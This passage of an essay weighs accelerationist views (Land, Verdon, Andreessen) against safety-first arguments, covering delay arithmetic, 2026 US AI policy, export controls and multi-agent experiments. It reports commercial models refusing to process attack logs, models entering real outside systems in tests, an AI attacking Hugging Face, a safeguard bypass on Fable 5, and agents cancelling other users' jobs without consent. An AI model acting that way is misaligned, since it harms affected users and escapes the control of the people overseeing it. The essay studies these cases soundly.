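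### Accelerationism without Land's ending

Andreessen credits Land with the phrase "techno-capital machine". He also adopts the word accelerationism, which he defines as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes Land, Beff Jezos and bayeslord alongside Adam Smith and Ada Lovelace. The list also includes John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel, and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who later supported Mussolini.

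Andreessen leaves out what Land thought the process would do to people. Land called mankind the loop's temporary host, whereas Andreessen writes that the machine "serves us". Andreessen also omits the argument from entropy and e/acc's readiness to let intelligence leave biology behind. He wants the human population to grow to 50 billion or more, and insists that we "will always be the masters of technology".

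Andreessen gives little support for that promise beyond calling the opposite view a victim mentality. He later accepts that machines take away some of our choices by making decisions for us, but says abundance gives us more than enough freedom to make up for it. People in that position might be rich and comfortable, but it isn't clear that they would be in charge. He also relies on competition to drive the spiral. If a company that lets machines decide can undercut one that waits for human approval, the same competition will erode human control, and he gives no reason to expect otherwise.

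Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised a related worry in a friendly reply, "My techno-optimism" (November 2023). Buterin agrees that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm. But he thinks which technologies we develop matters as well as how fast we develop them, and that the profit motive alone won't lead to the right ones. He would favour technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, over those that help attackers. He also thinks AI deserves special caution because it could overtake us as the dominant species.

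Other readers were much less friendly. The Pixel Envy blog post *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* calls the text a collection of right-libertarian fantasies with an underlying "dark, deeply pessimistic worldview". Its writer accepts that progress is good but objects that Andreessen uses absolute claims to shut out disagreement and fact-checking.

### Enemies and a charge of murder

The manifesto also has a list of enemies, which Andreessen says are bad ideas and not bad people. He describes a sixty-year campaign of "demoralization" under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". (The last is an odd enemy for an investor who spreads his money over hundreds of companies.)

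Andreessen is especially hostile to the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should hold back a technology that might do serious harm until they have good evidence it is safe. He says its inventors meant to stop civilian nuclear power. Historians usually trace it instead to West German environmental policy of the 1970s, including clean-air rules. His complaint about nuclear power still has some merit. Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than reactors do, so a country that burned coal out of fear of reactors chose the more dangerous fuel.

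Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he calls deaths that AI would have prevented, had it not been slowed, "a form of murder".

Suppose, in the case most favorable to Andreessen's argument, that AI would end all death on the day it arrived. A one-year delay would then allow about 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of the 8 billion people alive. Human extinction would kill all 8 billion, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The delay would therefore save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

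This calculation counts only people now alive and weighs every death equally, whatever the person's age. It also assumes the delay creates no dangers of its own. If future generations count, the threshold is far lower, because extinction would prevent all of them from living. It also falls if AI would prevent only some deaths, because fewer people would then die because of a year's delay.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) puts the median expert forecast of extinction at around 5%. On that figure, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it removes more than 15% of the risk. If the chance of extinction is below 0.75%, a year's delay isn't worthwhile even if it removes all the risk. Andreessen thinks the fears are unwarranted, so he presumably believes the risk is that low. But calling his opponents murderers doesn't settle a disagreement about a probability, since by the same reasoning it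 would also be murder to rush out an AI that kills people.

### What a year's delay would buy

Andreessen could also reply that delay might not reduce the risk. Careful laboratories might stop while reckless ones carry on, or researchers might learn little about safety until they have the dangerous systems to study.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread concern about AI, takes up the question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom also counts only people now alive, and compares AI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy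 when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't show whether we should wait a year. To address that question, Bostrom uses models in which safety research lowers the risk over time. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. Waiting does little good if the research is very slow, and needn't be long if it is very fast. In many scenarios the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, since researchers should learn fastest once they can test the real system. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, but he still recommends slowing down at the point where Andreessen would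 want to press on.

The model also exaggerates the harm of a short delay. In the model, everyone has the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which for 8 billion people would mean 200 million deaths. Bostrom's own figure for actual deaths is 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. With the real death rate, the first year of waiting does about a third as much harm as the model implies.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds that waiting isn't safe in itself, because existing systems can do harm in the meantime. A month's pause is worth taking if it removes more danger from later development than it adds during the wait. But a laboratory that pauses will have more computing power when it resumes, so it could then move faster than before and lose some of the safety it had gained.

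Delaying AI development reduces risk only if safety researchers make progress in that time. A year of rigorous testing might lower the risk by several percentage points.

In the LessWrong discussion of his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he wouldn't, all things considered, endorse its focus on existing people. A reader predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for speed anyway. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

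### The manifesto in Washington

Andreessen calls techno-optimism a material philosophy, not a political one. Meyer (2023) disagreed the day after the manifesto appeared, in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and Andreessen's career since then supports Meyer's view. He now sits on President Trump's council of science advisers (Basu, 2026, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*). In June 2026 he also joined the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs* that his firm has billions at stake in decisions the board helps to shape, and that his financial disclosure remains secret.

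US policy was already moving toward Andreessen's position. In January 2025 Trump cancelled an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Basu writes of an "accelerationist AI doctrine", which the investor David Sacks did most to shape. In May 2026 Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic, alarmed the White House enough that it considered reviewing such models before release. Sacks and industry leaders objected that a 90-day review could slow American laboratories while China raced ahead, and Trump weakened the plan. The argument that prevailed was more about China than abundance, and Basu doesn't single out Andreessen's part in it.

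In October Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". One of them, Scott Kupor, used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The force has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), so Kupor's place on it matters less than it might seem.

Congress and the voters have been harder to win over. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The following month Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that opposes candidates who want stricter AI rules. Sledge (2026) tracked its spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. According to a summary of his figures in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future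 AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York and who lost his race.

The November elections went worse for the industry. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted cryptocurrency and AI money together and found that the side it backed had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Those results don't prove that voters were thinking about AI. The money may still discourage legislators who saw what happened to Bores from writing bills of their own.

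On 19 November 2026, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Business Standard. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), based on White House pool reports, gives the same quotation. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) instead quotes him as saying "globalist regulation", which would rule out international controls but leave room for American ones. In both versions, he added that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management, which is more cautious than the manifesto.

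Trump's government also regulates AI when it sees a threat to national security. It forced a company to withdraw two models in June, and days before the speech it restricted Chinese companies' remote access to American AI chips in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil. In his manifesto, Andreessen calls technology "the ultimate open society", but he also wants America to stay ahead of its autocratic rivals. The chip rule serves that second aim by making technology less open.

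## Where the three views part, and what the evidence shows

Accelerationists as a group are as inconsistent as Andreessen about who should control AI. Land, Verdon and Andreessen all either oppose slowing AI down or see no use in trying. They disagree about whether humanity must survive, whether anyone can steer the process, and whether competition will keep AI safe. Their safety-first opponents think AI should advance only as fast as people can show it to be safe.

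### Must humanity survive?

| | What will happen to people | What ought to last |
|---|---|---|
| Land | They don't survive | Intelligence, human or not |
| Verdon | Some merge with machines, and those who stay as they are die out | Growing intelligence, in any material |
| Andreessen | They multiply and stay in charge | Humanity |
| Safety-first | They may die out if AI arrives before anyone can control it | Humanity, and for some people other minds too |

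The first column contains predictions and the second contains value judgements. Suppose Land and Andreessen could watch an accurate film of the next thousand years, in which machines gradually replace people. Andreessen would have to admit that his prediction was wrong, but he could still call the outcome a catastrophe while Land was unconcerned. Watching more of the film would not show whose value judgement was right.

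Someone can also share Land's prediction but reject his attitude to it. A safety campaigner who believes that nothing human will survive the near future has a strong reason to demand a halt to AI development.

In an interview, 文化纵横's *4700亿美元蒸发后，美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘* (2026), the Chinese legal scholar Zheng Ge says that people are fuel in Land's version of accelerationism and beneficiaries in e/acc's. He also says that Land's goal is for humanity to leave the stage, but the line he quotes from "Meltdown" is a forecast rather than a goal. His description of e/acc fits Andreessen, whose manifesto he treats as the movement's programme, much better than it fits Verdon.

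Evidence can bear on the predictions, and some of it already counts against Andreessen's promise of permanent mastery. Models from several companies entered real outside systems during tests in 2026, and Anthropic reported in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026) that its own models had discounted signs that the systems were real. These incidents show that building software doesn't guarantee control over it, but they are far from machines replacing us, because the models were pursuing tasks that people had set.

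Land's prediction is also unproven, since no industry yet runs without human workers and customers. His clay analogy would look much stronger if machines began to build and run power stations and chip factories by themselves. If developers showed that their control methods still worked on systems more capable than the people checking them, his prediction would look weaker. Neither result would show what ought to last, because, as Hume argued, facts alone don't establish what ought to be.

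Verdon may be at peace with his own replacement, but that doesn't entitle him to accept it for eight billion other people. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) attacks the hope that machines or merged minds will be a "worthy successor" to humankind, and calls its believers a cult. Calling them a cult doesn't refute them, but her complaint that a few very rich people are risking everyone else's future on this hope is harder to answer.

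### Can anyone steer the process?

Land says nobody can command the process. Verdon calls progress inevitable but campaigns as though regulators could stifle it. Andreessen must think they can, since he calls slowing AI a form of murder. People who put safety first agree with Andreessen that governments can slow AI, and want governments to be able to stop it as well.

The US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's AI models in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who defend important software. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled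 both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models returned the next day.

During those weeks Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government early access to future models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security. OpenAI took notice and, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 to only a few partners on 26 June. The government approved a general launch by 8 July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the result as a licence in all but name.

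A government delayed two companies by a few weeks and changed the safeguards on one product. It acted within three days of the release, which counts somewhat against Land's claim that political decisions come too late. But Land always allowed for temporary brakes, so a 19-day halt doesn't contradict him.

Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, argues that export controls on AI must fail. He compares them with the American attempt to restrict encryption software in the 1990s, which the government largely gave up because it couldn't contain published mathematics. He says a trained model is a file that anyone can send across a border in seconds.

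This argument is good, but it does not apply to Fable 5, which ran on servers that Anthropic could close to users and immediately did. Cody's explanation, that the order did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5, is better. Anthropic's tests support him, since GPT-5.5 and several older models found the same flaws. Restricting one company therefore achieved little, though an order covering all of them might have achieved more.

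Cody's point about files does apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the files of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July, and no government can recall them. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control at publication but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

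Chips are the obvious chokepoint, because they are physical objects and few factories can make the best ones. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects to need twelve or more if it loses all access to computing overseas, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a company forecast, not a measured effect, but doubling the interval would be a substantial delay. It would slow only one side, however, and a government that slows its rival to stay ahead is still taking part in the race.

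A lasting halt would be much harder. Suppose five companies or governments could each build the next generation of AI, and each has a 95% chance of keeping to a halt in any one year. The chance that all five keep to it for a year is 0.95⁵, or 77%. Over ten years it falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or 8%. If the halt depended instead on a single, equally reliable supplier of essential equipment, the chance of it lasting ten years would be 60%. The calculation treats the five decisions as independent. In practice one defection would tempt the others, while inspections might make defections rarer.

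Some critics reject the idea that technology has a course of its own. Zheng says that Land and the Silicon Valley accelerationists both treat technology as an autonomous force and politics as a speed bump. For him, what matters is who owns a technology and how they use it. Maréchal objects that politicians and journalists now take for granted that AI will transform everything and that we can "only adapt", when particular billionaires are choosing to build it. Farrell (2026), in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, praises the science writer Adam Becker for arguing that dreams of limitless growth hide the political choices that people actually have.

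They are right that executives, not machines, decided to build data centres, but Land can grant this. His argument about wages requires only that a firm which refuses to automate will lose to one that doesn't, so that no single refusal changes much. The disagreement is about how easily others can replace whoever refuses. A mill owner who refused to use power looms was easy to replace, but a maker of the most advanced chips is not, at least for some years, and that gives its government real influence.

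People in the industry also disagree about what would speed AI up. Zheng reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they cut the profits that pay for the next leading model. The researcher Nathan Lambert replied that open models slow the leading laboratories but speed the spread of AI through the economy. Ball's reasoning fits Land's loop, in which past profits supply new capital. If Ball is right, Verdon's support for open models is slowing frontier AI development, which Verdon wants to advance.

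Buterin's proposal, d/acc, assumes that people can steer technological progress by choosing which technologies to speed up. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. In his most recent full statement, from January 2025 (Buterin, 2025, *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?*, a Chinese translation), he still prefers protective technologies, as he did in his reply to Andreessen, and wants technology to spread power, not hand it to a small elite. He counts open-source vaccines and cleaner indoor air among the past year's progress. In case defence falls behind, he suggests building the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

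Vaccines fit this programme easily, but general-purpose AI doesn't. A request to find a flaw in a program can come from someone who wants to repair it or someone who wants to break in. Anthropic dealt with this by giving Mythos 5 to trusted defenders only, in a programme that had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, by Cody's account. That put defence first, as Buterin wants, but it left a company and a government to decide who got the tool, which is the concentration of power he wants to avoid.

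An interruption of a few weeks is too short to settle the argument with Land. To test his claim that nobody can control the process, governments would have to spend years holding back a model that was clearly ahead of all others, while rivals had the chips to build one as good. Repeated failures would be good evidence for Land's claim, while a single lasting success would refute it.

### Does competition keep AI safe?

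Land expects competition to produce machine intelligence, and his view doesn't depend on competition protecting anyone. Verdon thinks many rival AIs will keep one another in check, and fears a single dominant one. Andreessen sees competition as the way to spread AI's benefits, and suspects that big companies want safety rules to avoid competition. Safety advocates reply that competitive pressure leads rivals to skip precautions, and that everyone suffers if one of them fails badly enough.

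The danger of concentrated power is a strong argument for decentralisation. In his analysis for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner points out that under the present system an administration could secretly give its own party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other. He accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants public rules and court review. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the government still hadn't published its framework.

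文化纵横's interview gives a practical example. An OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, and Hugging Face needed to analyse the logs. According to Zheng, safeguards made several commercial models refuse to process them. The analysis could go ahead only because GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, was available to run locally.

These are good reasons to fear a monopoly, but they don't show that a free market will prevent one. Lu (2026), in *技术加速主义不是资本主义未来的答案，而是问题本身*, argues that market-driven acceleration has put AI models, computing power and data in the hands of a few American firms within a few years, far faster than in earlier technological revolutions. He estimates that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China about 25%. Lu is arguing for China's state-led approach, and the spread of cheap open models counts against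 his argument. Still, anyone who wants variety may need a government to protect it.

Two studies from late 2026 test whether several AI agents look after a common interest as well as one does. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, ran 77 scenarios in which several users wanted parts of the same limited resource. In some runs one agent served everybody. In others each user had a separate agent, and the agents could send one another messages. These are the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings, as a share of the best possible outcome:

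| Task | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | One per user, with a leader or extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent for everyone, except in the largest groups |
| Getting software fixes in before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Booking urgent patients at a full clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

In the fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, a single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did. The separate agents sent the request to the agent that placed the order in 94 to 99% of completed runs, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47 to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues then repeated failed runs, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the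 block.

Larger groups also did less. Among agents running Claude Sonnet 5, 66% took at least one action when four agents shared the computing budget, but only 10% did when sixteen shared it. Agents running GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times a run. The group usually scored higher when this happened, so a high group score can hide bad treatment of individuals.

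*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) removed the conflict between users. A manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running the same Claude model, wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to catch at least 27. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and money, and the researchers compared their choice with that of one agent working alone.

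A team of agents that behaves well on one task may behave badly on another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the lone agent's software did. With the two least capable models, the gap was about 5 points or less. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

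Diffusion of responsibility seems to have been the main cause in the sepsis task. Each agent kept to its own part, and often none dealt with failures of the program as a whole. The lone agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the five models, but shrank to 4 once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation worked less well for the recommender.

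Verdon would want agents to check one another, but in this study mutual review didn't reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of safety and giving the whole team a written safety specification worked best, and also helped in the worst runs of the sepsis task, which matter most for safety.

None of this is a market. The sepsis team resembles a company department, with one goal and one model throughout. The agents sharing a computing budget served different people, but nobody had to pay for computing. Hayek would have predicted trouble without prices. No agent lost customers by behaving badly or had a rival with a reason to expose its mistakes.

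The single agent also had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers told it to serve everyone and gave it no owner to favour. The results therefore can't show whether one powerful AI would be safer than many, because they don't cover the feared case of an owner using that AI against everyone else.

They are more informative about harms that markets leave out of prices, such as harms to public safety. Public safety is therefore more like the free computing budget than like cloth or shoes. Here the agents needed someone to take responsibility or a rule that applied to all of them, and with that help separate agents sometimes did better than a single one. That is compatible with the few simple rules Verdon says he might accept one day, but the researchers had to add the help from outside.

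A fairer test would let agents trade the shared resource, charge them for harm to others, and run until the careless ones went out of business. It would also include a central agent that secretly favoured its owner. If competing agents then avoided serious accidents without outside rules, Verdon's case would be much stronger, though not for accidents that would destroy the careless agent's competitors too.
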